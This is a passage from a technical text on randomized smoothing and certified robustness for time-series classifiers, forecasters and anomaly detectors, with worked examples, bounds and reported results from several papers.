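4. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the first cloud. The shift brings the centre closer by (norm of δ)/σ standard deviations, so "walking" keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − (norm of δ)/σ). This stays above one half as long as the norm of δ is below σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

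With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, "walking" still gets at least 61% of the votes after a shift of 0.5, but could get as little as 45% after a shift of 0.7.

Because the half-space is itself a possible base model, nobody can prove a larger radius than Cohen and colleagues' from the vote share alone. Two earlier guarantees for the same procedure gave smaller radii. Any further improvement requires a different noise distribution or more knowledge of f.

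The toy walking classifier with weights of 0.05 is such a half-space. For the window with a score of 0.3, noise with σ = 0.5 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25. The vote share is Φ(0.3/0.25) = Φ(1.2) = 0.885, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The attack described earlier lowered each of the 100 readings by just over 0.06, a change with an L2 norm of just over 0.6, so the certified radius equals the distance at which the attack starts to work.

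Smoothing didn't make this classifier more robust, because it never changes the label of a two-class linear model and only measures the distance to the boundary. It can help a deep network, whose errors near a window may lie in regions too small to change the majority vote among noisy copies of that window. But the certified radius can then be far too small. Cohen and colleagues construct a base model with a curved decision boundary for which the smoothed classifier g gives the same label everywhere, yet the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius.

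### Counting votes

Nobody can compute the vote share of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their prediction procedure runs f on n noisy copies of the input, compares the counts of the two most frequent labels, and abstains if the difference could plausibly be due to chance. With 100 copies, an error probability of 0.001 and votes for only two labels, the procedure returns the leading label only if it gets at least 67 votes.

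Certification takes more care:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on n fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on the vote share that is correct with probability 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the candidate won the first count, perhaps partly by luck.

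Suppose that σ is 0.5, α is 0.001, and f gives all of 1,000 copies the same label. The vote share could still be below 1, since a share of p produces 1,000 agreeing votes with probability p^1000. This probability falls to 0.001 at

p = 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931.

The lower bound is therefore 0.9931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is 2.46, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. If only 950 of the copies agree, the bound drops to about 0.925 and the radius to 0.72.

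More copies help slowly, even when all of them agree:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on the vote share | Certified radius (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

The standard bound, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is somewhat too cautious. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) replaces it with a randomized version and proves that no valid interval is tighter. When all copies agree, the new bound is (α/w)^(1/n), where w is a random number between 0 and 1. A typical w of 0.5 raises the radius for 1,000 copies from 1.23 to 1.25, so there was little room for improvement. The paper also gives a way to stop sampling early, once there are enough votes to decide whether a window is robust at a chosen radius.

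*LipNeXt* (2026), which favours networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that a method with any chance α of a false certificate is unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering α takes significantly more copies. The first objection holds wherever a guarantee must be absolute. The second is weaker, because lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million requires 2,000 agreeing copies instead of 1,000 for the same radius, or reduces the radius from 1.23 to 1.10 with the same number of copies. Certification still requires running the network thousands of times, and α applies to each window separately, so the chance of at least one false certificate can grow as a sensor produces windows all day.

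An attacker inside the certified radius can't change the smoothed model's label but may be able to make it abstain. In the worked example, a perturbation of 1.2 could push the vote share down to 52.5%, which is usually too close to a tie to call with 1,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a margin as well. If the winner must keep at least 60% of the votes, the same formula gives a radius of 0.5 × (2.46 − 0.25), or about 1.1.

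### A spike of 1.23 or an offset of 0.12

If a window of 100 readings has a certified L2 radius of 1.23, a spike just under 1.23 in a single reading can't change the label. A constant offset of c in every reading has an L2 norm of c × √100 = 10c, so the certificate covers offsets only up to 0.12.

For the sine wave of amplitude 1 in the earlier table, the radius covers the gain error and typical independent noise, but not the delay, the drift or the stuck sensor. The certificate is therefore weaker against the slow, shared errors that sensors often produce than against isolated errors.

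### Noise shaped like the fault

A developer can change this by changing the noise. Let S be the covariance matrix of the noise, which holds the variance for each reading and the covariance for each pair. Multiplying independent noise of standard deviation 1 by a matrix L with LL′ = S produces noise with this covariance. If L⁻¹x is treated as the input, and multiplication by L as the first step of the base model, the problem is the original one with σ = 1. The theorem then certifies every change d for which

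d′S⁻¹d < Φ⁻¹(p)².

For independent noise, S⁻¹ is 1/σ² times the identity matrix, and the condition becomes the usual one on the L2 norm. In general, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where the noise is strongest.

The simplest use is a separate noise level for each channel. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) varies the noise level across input dimensions, on the grounds that some dimensions matter more to the label than others. For the wristband described earlier, with noise of 0.01 g on acceleration and 7.5 beats a minute on heart rate, a vote share of 0.9931 would certify the label against a spike of up to 0.025 g or 18 beats a minute.

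Separate levels don't solve the problem of constant offsets, because the noise is still independent from reading to reading. Noise with a shared part does. Add to each copy the usual independent noise with σ = 0.5 and also one random offset, with standard deviation 0.5, that is the same for all 100 readings. The variance of the noise in the direction of a constant offset rises from 0.25 to

0.25 + 100 × 0.25 = 25.25.

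An offset of c then gives d′S⁻¹d = 100c²/25.25, which stays below 2.46² for any c up to 1.24. At the same vote share, the largest certified changes are:

| Change to 100 readings | Independent noise only | With a random shared offset |
|---|---|---|
| One spike | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Constant offset | 0.12 | 1.24 |
| Drift from zero to a final value | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Alternating between +c and −c | 0.12 | 0.12 |

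A shared random slope does the same for drift. If the noise also includes a ramp from zero to a random final value with standard deviation 0.5, the certified drift is at least 1.25.

These gains depend on the vote share staying the same. The base model now has to correctly label copies that are shifted up or down by 0.5 or more, which the toy walking classifier can't do. The shared offset alone moves its score by a standard deviation of 2.5, so the vote share for the window with a score of 0.3 falls from 88% to 55%. The certified offset is 0.06, exactly as before. Correlated noise can certify a tolerance for offsets only if the base model already has that tolerance or has learned it from training on such noise.

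S must also be the same for the original and the altered window, because the proof compares two noise distributions of the same shape. Setting the noise from each window's own standard deviation breaks this condition, because a perturbation also changes that standard deviation.

### Noise before z-normalization

Many systems z-normalize each window before passing it to the network. If the software adds the smoothing noise after this step, the radius applies to normalized windows, and its size in sensor units varies from window to window.

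Suppose two normalized windows of 100 readings each have a certified radius of 1.23. Before normalization, the window from a resting wrist has a standard deviation of 0.02 g, and the window from a walk has one of 0.2 g. A spike of 0.1 g on a reading equal to the mean changes the normalized walking window by 0.50 in the L2 norm, well inside the radius, but changes the normalized resting window by 4.6, far outside it. A window's radius in sensor units is roughly 1.23 times its standard deviation, or about 0.25 g for the walk and 0.025 g at rest. The claim that no perturbation under 0.1 g can change the label would therefore be true of the walking window but false of the resting one.

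To certify a fixed amount in g, the software has to work in this order:

1. Add noise in g to the raw window.
2. Z-normalize each noisy copy with that copy's own mean and standard deviation.
3. Run the network and count the votes.

The theorem allows this because f can be any function, including one that starts with z-normalization. The drawback is that every window gets the same noise level. Noise of 0.05 g barely changes the walking signal but overwhelms the resting signal, and z-normalization then scales up a window that is mostly noise. The votes for the resting window may be so divided that the procedure abstains.

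If the noise is added before z-normalization, the normalization removes any random offset shared by all time steps, so the offset can be arbitrarily large without changing any votes. As the scale of the offset grows without limit, the certificate comes to restrict only the part of a perturbation that remains after subtracting its mean, and so it covers constant offsets of any size. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) proves a general result of this kind for models that first project the input onto fewer dimensions, where the certificate places no limit on changes that the projection removes. Its experiments use images and discard the directions in which the data vary least. Z-normalization discards the mean of each sensor window, which can be useful for classification. On a wrist accelerometer, for example, the mean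 reflects the arm's tilt relative to gravity, which may help distinguish sleeping from sitting.

### Training the base model

A large certified radius requires a base model that labels noisy copies correctly, but training only on clean windows gives the network no examples of them. In a CAPTURE-24 window of 3,000 numbers, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 27, half the norm of the z-normalized window, so almost no noisy copy lies near the clean window.

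Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base model on noisy copies, with the same σ as for smoothing. They justify this on the grounds that the cross-entropy averaged over noisy copies, which training lowers, is an upper bound on the cross-entropy of the averaged probability. The averaged probability is a smooth approximation of the vote share.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, add adversarial training. They first needed an attack on the smoothed model, and here the same two quantities behave very differently. Suppose the attacker can choose between two altered windows and tests each on two noisy copies:

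| | Probability of the correct label on the two copies | Average of the two losses | Loss of the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window A | 0.90 and 0.01 | 2.36 | 0.79 |
| Window B | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An attack that maximizes the average loss selects A, because one copy with a very low probability for the correct label dominates the average. But the smoothed model is more likely to fail on B, where the classifier gives another label a higher probability on both copies. Salman and colleagues instead maximize the loss computed from the average probability, and report that attacks on the average loss had been ineffective.

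One round of their training works as follows:

1. Draw m noise patterns for a window.
2. Run PGD on the window. At each step, average the probability of the correct label over the m noisy copies and move the window in the direction that raises the loss of this average. Use the same noise patterns at every step.
3. Add the same m patterns to the finished adversarial window and train the base model on the results, with the original label.

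They used one to eight patterns in training, because each requires a separate pass through the network, and up to 128 when testing the attack. With one pattern, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base model.

Cohen and colleagues' own certification procedure then gave these certified accuracies for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| L2 radius | Training with noise | Training with noise and attacks |
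|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Each figure comes from the best model for that radius, and Salman and colleagues chose from a much larger set of models. This favours their method slightly, but with 10,000 test images it can't explain gaps of 11 to 16 points. Ordinary adversarial training of the base model produced noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it prepares f for altered windows without noise, and the vote uses only noisy ones.

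Adversarial training raises the vote share here, which gives a larger proven radius under the theorem. It is less clear whether these gains carry over to sensor data. Dong and colleagues found that plain smoothing performed only modestly on the UCR archive and gave weak guarantees on the least robust datasets. These results are partly due to their use of an older, looser bound. In the worked example, where the vote share is 0.9931, that bound gives a radius of 1.01 instead of 1.23.

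### Longer windows and L-infinity limits

A guarantee in the L-infinity norm must cover every pattern of changes up to ε per reading. In a window of d readings, the L2 norm of these changes can be as large as ε√d, so a certified L2 radius R gives an L-infinity radius of R/√d. For R = 1.23, the L-infinity radius is 0.12 with 100 readings and 0.022 with the 3,000 numbers in a CAPTURE-24 window. Salman and colleagues used this conversion on CIFAR-10, whose images contain 3,072 numbers. Their best model had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at an L-infinity limit of 2/255, which is less than a hundredth of the brightness scale.

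Replacing Gaussian noise with another kind of independent noise hardly improves the certifiable L-infinity radius. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) proves that if the noise for every reading is drawn independently from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, the radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d at a fixed noise level and vote share, where d is the number of readings. The hard case is a constant offset added to every reading. When the readings are summed, the offset accumulates while the noise mostly cancels, so a base model that uses the sum can easily tell the shifted window from the original. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.9931 and 100 readings, the theorem limits the radius to at most 0.43 for all noise of this kind. Uniform noise does much worse than Gaussian noise, although it might seem the natural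 match for a limit on each reading. With the same σ and number of readings, its radius is at most 0.017 at any vote share.

A shared random offset handles that particular hard case, but correlated noise does not escape the limit in general. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for any noise distribution, the variance of the noise on nearly every reading must grow in proportion to d if an L-infinity guarantee is to hold for every base model. This is because the allowed set contains many unrelated patterns with the same Euclidean length as the constant offset, and the noise has to be strong along a large share of them. The alternating change in the earlier table is one such pattern, and the shared offset left its limit at 0.12. Correlated noise is therefore useful against a fault of known shape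 but not against an attacker who can choose the sign of every change.

The theorem of Blum and colleagues establishes how fast the noise must grow but gives little indication of how much a given window needs. To certify an L-infinity limit of 0.1 on 3,000 readings at a vote share of 0.9931, Gaussian smoothing requires σ = 2.2, more than twice the standard deviation of a z-normalized signal. For the same case, the theorem's lower bound is only about 0.02. Later work has not routinely reported large L-infinity radii for smoothing. For example, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification but still finds small radii, which it attributes to theoretical limits.

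Blum and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions the required noise eventually hides the useful information. This holds only if the task doesn't become more tolerant of noise as the dimension d grows, and Cohen and colleagues show that it can. Suppose a classifier uses one second of data at 25 readings a second and has a certified radius of 1.23 with σ = 0.5. A new sensor takes 100 readings a second, and the software averages each group of four and passes the averages to the same classifier. Averaging four readings halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so σ can double to 1.0 without affecting the votes, and the radius doubles to 2.46. The certified offset is about 0.25 for both sensors (1.23/√25 and 2.46/√100).

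A higher sampling rate therefore does not necessarily weaken the guarantee when the label depends on slow movements that averaging preserves. Covering more time with a longer window helps only if the extra readings also carry evidence for the label. For example, ten seconds of walking contain more evidence than one second, but a longer recording does not make a single abnormal heartbeat easier to recognise.

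## Guarantees for forecasts and anomaly scores

Smoothing a classifier relies on many noisy copies of an input getting the same label. A forecaster that predicts a household's electricity use may return 1,000 different numbers for 1,000 noisy copies, so a vote can't pick one. The obvious alternative is to average the outputs, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) does for models that predict paths of movement. An average can be a reasonable forecast, but its guarantee is weak.

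### Why the average gives weak bounds

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, met this problem with object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes in an image. Suppose every output of the base model lies between l and u, and the outputs for noisy copies average g. After a perturbation with an L2 norm of r, the average stays between the two values of

l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − l)/(u − l)) ± r/σ).

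If an electricity forecaster's outputs lie between 0 and 10 kW and average 2 kW over the noisy copies, the average is guaranteed to stay between 0.33 and 5.63 kW under a perturbation of norm σ. These limits would be the same even if every noisy forecast were within 0.1 kW of the average. If the forecaster could output up to 100 kW, the upper limit would rise to 14.6 kW, and with no maximum output there would be no upper limit.

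The bound uses only the average, so it has to allow for rare but extreme outputs. For example, a base model might predict 0 for 99.9% of the noisy copies and 1,000 for the rest, which gives an average of 1. A perturbation of norm σ can raise the share of extreme outputs to 1.8% and the average to 18. If the extreme output were a million, the average would rise from 1,000 to about 18,000. The median would be 0 in all these cases.

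### Percentile smoothing

Chiang and colleagues therefore replace the average with a percentile. Let h_p(x) be the value that a share p of the noisy outputs f(x + ε) do not exceed. The smoothed forecast is usually the median, h_0.5(x). Its bound follows from the Gaussian theorem for classifiers:

1. Pick a value u and ask whether each noisy forecast is at or below it. This question has two possible answers, so it turns the forecaster into a classifier with two labels.
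2. If a share q of the noisy forecasts is at or below u, the theorem ensures that a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ) is still there after a perturbation of norm r.
3. Choose u so that q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). The share in step 2 is then at least p, so the percentile h_p of the altered window can't exceed u.
4. The same argument for forecasts above a value gives the lower limit.

Together, these steps show that

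h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), with a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

For the median, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, and the limits are these percentiles of the noisy forecasts for the unaltered window:

| L2 norm of the perturbation | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| σ/2 | 31st percentile | 69th percentile |
| σ | 16th percentile | 84th percentile |
| 2σ | 2.3rd percentile | 97.7th percentile |

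If the 16th and 84th percentiles of the electricity forecasts are 1.9 and 2.1 kW, no perturbation of norm σ or less can move the median outside that range. For the same perturbation, the average was guaranteed only to stay between 0.33 and 5.63 kW.

The bound can be exact, as it is for the earlier straight-line forecaster with weights of −1 and 2. That model predicts 1.4 from readings of 1.0 and 1.2. Noise with σ = 0.1 gives its forecasts a standard deviation of 0.1 × √5 = 0.22, so the 16th and 84th percentiles are 1.18 and 1.62. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.1 can move the forecast by at most 0.22, which is exactly the distance to either percentile. Here, as with the toy walking classifier, smoothing only measures the model's sensitivity.

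The bound is much wider when noisy forecasts fall into separate groups. Suppose 60% of the forecasts are 2 kW because a heater seems to be off, and 40% are 8 kW because it seems to be on. The median is 2 kW, but the upper limit jumps to 8 kW once the perturbation exceeds 0.25σ. The average would be 4.4 kW, which the base model never predicts.

### Stable does not mean correct

The percentile bound limits how far a forecast can move, but does not measure how accurate it is. A forecaster that predicts 5 kW for every window has the narrowest limits, since its upper and lower limits are both 5. The straight-line forecaster's limits are 1.18 and 1.62 regardless of the next reading. Once that reading is known, a developer can use the limits to bound the error under attack, which is at most 0.32 if the reading is 1.3 and 1.82 if it is 3.0. The average of these error bounds over a test set is a more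 useful measure than the average width of the limits.

Chiang and colleagues apply the bound to each coordinate separately, and a developer can do the same for each hour of a multi-hour forecast. However, the smoothed forecast can then lose a peak that appears in every noisy forecast. For example, if three equally common noisy forecasts for three hours are (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), the median for every hour is 0. If the height of the peak matters, the developer can instead smooth the maximum of each noisy forecast, which is 5 in all three, because the theorem applies to any single number computed from the output.

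### Sampling and denoising

In practice, the percentiles must be estimated from a sample. Chiang and colleagues sort the sampled outputs and choose limits further out than the required percentiles to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 forecasts, a perturbation of norm σ and an error probability of 0.001 for each limit, the limits are roughly the 124th and 877th sorted forecasts, instead of the 159th and 841st. For the straight-line forecaster, this widens the limits from 0.22 to about 0.26 on either side.

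For perturbations with a norm above 2.46σ, even the most extreme of 1,000 forecasts is not a reliable limit. The same ceiling applies to a classifier with 1,000 agreeing votes. If a developer wants all 48 limits of a 24-hour forecast to hold at the same time with a probability of 99.9%, they can divide the error probability of 0.001 by 48.

Chiang and colleagues tested their method on a detector that had not been trained on noisy images. Smoothing reduced its average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, from 48.7% to 31.9%. The certified average precision was 4.2% for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.36. An attack lowered the share of objects found by 1.1%, so they conclude that the bound is probably loose. But the attack estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies, and a stronger attack might have lowered that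 share further.

A denoiser in front of the detector made a large difference. Without it, average precision after smoothing was 9.5%. Like z-normalization, a denoiser can be part of the base model without affecting the guarantee. For a sensor signal that changes slowly, a moving average could serve as the denoiser.

### Anomaly scores

The developer of an anomaly detector needs to know whether a perturbation can push the score across the alarm threshold. The score often has no upper limit, so the average is as unsuitable here as it is for forecasts. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues therefore smooth the score with a percentile, and the detector raises an alarm if h_p(x) exceeds the threshold. An alarm is certain to persist if the lower limit is also above the threshold. A window that raises no alarm is certain to stay that way if the upper limit is at or below the threshold. They also convert the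 resulting L2 guarantee into one for dynamic time warping.

With the median, this amounts to a vote in which every noisy copy whose score exceeds the threshold votes for an alarm. Other percentiles let the developer protect one kind of decision more strongly than the other. Suppose 95% of the noisy scores exceed the threshold for an anomalous window, and 2% do for a normal one. The certified radii are:

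| Score used for the alarm | Radius against hiding the anomaly | Radius against a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.64σ | 2.05σ |
| 90th percentile | 2.93σ | 0.77σ |

If the detector uses the 90th percentile of the scores, it raises an alarm when more than a tenth of the noisy copies score above the threshold. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide an anomaly but easier to cause a false alarm. The smoothing noise can itself raise the anomaly score, so the developer should choose the threshold using smoothed scores from normal data.

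If a detector compares forecasts with new readings and the attacker can change those readings too, a bound on the forecast alone is not enough. The noise and the certificate must cover both the new reading and the earlier window.

### Trimmed means

Trimmed-mean smoothing, which Rekavandi and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a compromise between the average and the median. The standard α-trimmed mean sorts the noisy outputs, discards a share α at each end, and averages the rest. Ten noisy forecasts of

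1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 50

have an average of 6.92. Discarding one value at each end gives 2.16, close to the median of 2.15.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) describes the guarantee in its comparison with newer methods. The user sets a probability P and an acceptable range around the base model's prediction for the clean window. The method then certifies a radius within which the smoothed output stays in that range with probability at least P.

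The trimming share determines how many noisy outputs may leave the range. With 100 noisy copies and α = 0.35, the trimmed mean is certain to be acceptable if no more than 35 outputs fall outside. If each output has a 75% chance of being acceptable, this happens about 99% of the time. By the Gaussian theorem, a window for which 99% of the noisy outputs are acceptable keeps a share of at least 75% under any perturbation up to

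σ × (Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)) = 1.65σ.

The percentile bound gives an output range for a known perturbation size, whereas the trimmed-mean guarantee takes the range as given and finds the perturbation size. The probability P in the trimmed-mean guarantee also differs in meaning from the confidence level in percentile smoothing. P allows the smoothed output to leave the range occasionally, because each output is computed from a limited number of random copies. The percentile bound applies to the exact median, which a deployed system can only estimate.

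The centre of the range also matters. If the base model predicts 2.0 for the clean window but the noisy forecasts cluster around 2.6, a range of 2.0 ± 0.5 excludes most of those forecasts even without an attack. The percentile bound would show a stable forecast near 2.6, which could be further from the true value than 2.0.

Evidence for trimmed means on realistic data is not encouraging. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), which studies a simplified model of very wide networks, tested trimming shares of 0.35 and 0.49. Both kept the error under attack stable on synthetic data with a single input, even after very long training, but performed poorly on synthetic data with many inputs and on real data. In the comparison in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, trimmed-mean smoothing worked best at the lowest of five noise levels, with a trimming share of 0.49,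 which makes it almost the median.

### Forecasts that are distributions

Many forecasting models predict a probability distribution instead of a single value. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) measures an attack's effect by how far it moves this distribution. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between matching percentiles of the predicted values before and after the attack. If one forecast gives equal probability to 1, 2 and 3, and another to 1, 2 and 6, the gaps are 0, 0 and 3, and the distance is 1.

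Robustness of a probabilistic forecast can be defined for two situations. In the first, an attacker alters readings in the input window, and the predicted distribution for each future time should barely change. In the second, the model forecasts again after new readings arrive, some of them possibly wrong, and the new forecast should agree with the old one for the times they both cover. The size of the perturbation in this second case is the distance between the new readings and the model's earlier predictions of them, so readings close to those predictions should change the forecast only slightly.

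#### What the theorem guarantees

For altered readings, Yoon and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the window and combine the forecasts into one distribution. They prove that, for very small perturbations of norm r, the distribution moves by at most

(r/σ) × ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(v))) dv,

where φ is the normal density and G(v) is the predicted probability of a value at or below v. If the smoothed forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the limit is r × s/σ. For the straight-line forecaster with σ = 0.1, this is 2.24r, which an attacker can reach.

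The bound is much looser when a forecast is uncertain for other reasons. If a model always predicts the same normal distribution with standard deviation 1, perturbations cannot change its forecast, but at σ = 0.1 the bound still allows a change of 10r. A corollary covers perturbations of any size, but its constant grows with the length of the window. Percentile smoothing also works for random outputs, so a developer can apply its bound directly to the combined forecasts for a perturbation of a given size.

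#### Results with DeepAR

Yoon and colleagues tested DeepAR, a recurrent network that draws a value from its predicted distribution and uses it to predict the next one. They compared smoothing with randomized training, which adds noise to the training series. DeepAR's inputs and targets come from the same series, so this noise affects both.

The attack had a limit of 1.0 on the L2 norm of the relative changes. For a window of 96 hourly readings, that allows a change of about 10% in every reading. The table gives the error at the last forecast step, as a share of the true values, before and under attack:

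| Dataset | Ordinary model | Smoothing | Randomized training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.036 → 0.210 | 0.043 → 0.192 | 0.022 → 0.117 | 0.023 → 0.099 |
| M4-Daily (mixed daily series) | 0.062 → 0.376 | 0.065 → 0.327 | 0.056 → 0.219 | 0.055 → 0.194 |
| Traffic | 0.183 → 0.435 | 0.229 → 0.389 | 0.179 → 0.378 | 0.213 → 0.348 |
| Electricity | 0.093 → 0.403 | 0.093 → 0.401 | 0.086 → 0.306 | 0.086 → 0.307 |

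Randomized training accounts for most of the improvement. Smoothing alone brings almost no improvement on the electricity dataset, where it used less noise. Yoon and colleagues write that randomized training tends to help at every attack size, but there are exceptions. On M4-Daily with an attack limit of 1.4, for example, the last-step error was 0.493 with randomized training and 0.442 without it.

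For the second situation, they added one wrong reading to the end of each series. On exchange rates, doubling the true value changed the ordinary model's later forecasts by 15.0%. Adding noise only to the new readings and to the model's own fed-back forecasts reduced the change to 10.1%. Randomized training alone reduced it to 3.6%, and the two together reduced it to 3.4%. But a forecaster that ignored new readings would score perfectly on this test. When the added reading was correct, smoothing increased the change from 0.3% to 2.4%.

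These figures are errors under particular attacks, not certified limits. The certificate also does not fully apply to the smoothing used against altered readings, because the software scaled the noise to each reading it received. An attack therefore changed the noise too, which the proof does not allow. For positive readings, adding the noise to their logarithms fixes this. A gain error of 10% then changes each logarithm by 0.095, which gives an L2 norm of 0.93 over 96 readings. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed median would stay between about the 3rd and 97th percentiles.

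### Attacks through other series

When a forecaster learns how several series move together, an attacker can change the forecast for one series by altering others. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) study this attack in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. Their attacker wants to change the forecast for one electricity customer but may alter only a few of the nine other customers' series.

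This attack has two versions. The fixed version runs PGD on all the other series and keeps only the changes to the few series it altered most. The random version learns a probability of altering each series and a distribution for the changes. Its limit on the number of altered series holds only on average, so a single draw can exceed it.

The fixed attack raised the forecasting error by 20% when it altered one series and by 102% when it altered five. The random version raised it by about 214% with an average limit of five series. Both attacks altered few series, but each reading in those series could change by half the largest value in the window, which is large for changes that Liu, Park and colleagues call imperceptible.

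#### Few large changes or many small ones

An L2 certificate of radius 1 covers a constant offset of up to 0.10 in all 96 readings of one series, but only 0.03 if the attacker shifts ten series together. It allows larger changes when fewer readings change, but not nearly as large as those in this attack. If the attack uses its full limit throughout one series, every reading changes by at least half its value, so the relative L2 norm is at least 0.5 × √96 = 4.9, or 49 times the relative noise level of 0.1 used for smoothing.

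Liu, Park and colleagues also prove a bound for smoothed forecasts of several series. For any threshold, the probability of a forecast at or below it changes by at most √d × r/σ, where d is the number of series. With ten series, this bound exceeds 100%, and so restricts nothing, once r is above 0.32σ. The half-space argument gives a tighter bound of 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, which does not depend on d. At r = 0.5σ, the first bound is 158% and the half-space bound is 20%.

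#### Training against a sparse attacker

Their other defence, min-max training, alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the forecaster fixed and train the random attack to raise its squared error.
2. Hold the attack fixed and train the forecaster to give the true future values a high probability despite the altered inputs.

The attack used in training may alter any series, because the series a real attacker will target is unknown. The table gives the quantile loss, which averages the errors of nine predicted percentiles, before the attack and when the attack can alter up to five series. The smoothed forecasters also had randomized training, so the difference between the middle two columns is the added effect of smoothing.

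| Dataset and attack | No defence | Randomized training | Smoothing | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, fixed | 0.228 → 0.277 | 0.157 → 0.273 | 0.153 → 0.265 | 0.184 → 0.169 |
| Electricity, fixed | 0.285 → 0.577 | 0.229 → 0.555 | 0.218 → 0.556 | 0.215 → 0.527 |
| Electricity, random | 0.291 → 0.914 | 0.237 → 0.842 | 0.224 → 0.928 | 0.234 → 0.527 |
| Wikipedia page views, random | 0.175 → 0.534 | 0.084 → 0.276 | 0.083 → 0.171 | 0.238 → 0.130 |

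Min-max training has the lowest loss under attack in every row, but it was also trained against attacks limited to five series. When the random attack was limited to three electricity series, the loss was 0.808 after min-max training, 0.725 without any defence and 0.458 with smoothing. Under the fixed attack on five electricity series, min-max training lowered the quantile loss but raised the average percentage error from 75% to 96%.

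In two rows, the loss after min-max training is lower with the attack than without it. This is possible because the attack is designed to halve or double the forecast, which can bring a poor forecast closer to the truth.

A guarantee can also be based on the number of altered series. A forecaster that uses only the target customer's history is unaffected by this attack, but it loses whatever the other series could add. A compromise is to divide the nine other series into five groups and train five forecasters, each on the target's history and one group. An attacker who alters two series can then affect at most two of the five forecasts. The median of all five stays between the lowest and highest of the three unaffected forecasts, however large the changes are. This guarantee fails if the attacker makes even tiny changes in all five groups. An L2 certificate is more useful in that case.

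## Defences built on signal statistics and time warping

The norm used in PGD training and L2 certificates measures a short delay as a large change. Three frameworks from one research group replace this norm. TSA-STAT limits how far an attack may change a window's statistics, DTW-AR limits the dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, and RO-TS trains against perturbations that are small under a smooth measure related to DTW. All three are based on the claim that norm-limited attacks can produce windows that really belong to another class, and that training on these windows with their original labels is harmful. A later method by Liu and colleagues converts an L2 certificate for anomaly detectors into a certificate for DTW distance.

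### TSA-STAT: attacks that preserve statistics

In TSA-STAT, Belkhouja and Doppa let the attacker change a window in any way that roughly preserves four statistics. These are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either the skewness (how lopsided the distribution of the readings is) or the kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). The attack computes each altered reading as a polynomial in the original reading x, usually of degree 1 or 2:

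altered reading = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x².

Every reading in the window has its own coefficients. Gradient descent chooses them to lower the sum of two terms:

- The label term is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the label the attacker wants. It stops falling once the wanted label leads by 20.
- The statistics term adds up the changes in the four statistics, and for each statistic it takes the channel with the largest change.

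The second term replaces PGD's projection step because there is no simple way to project a window onto a set defined by statistics.

Belkhouja and Doppa state a theorem that polynomial transformations can produce adversarial windows that added perturbations can't. The theorem makes sense for *universal* attacks, which apply the same coefficients to many windows, but not for a single window, where the difference between the altered and the original window is itself an added perturbation. If two windows have readings of 1 and 3 at the same time step, multiplying both by a coefficient a₁ of 1.1 raises them by 0.1 and 0.3, whereas a single added perturbation would raise both by the same amount.

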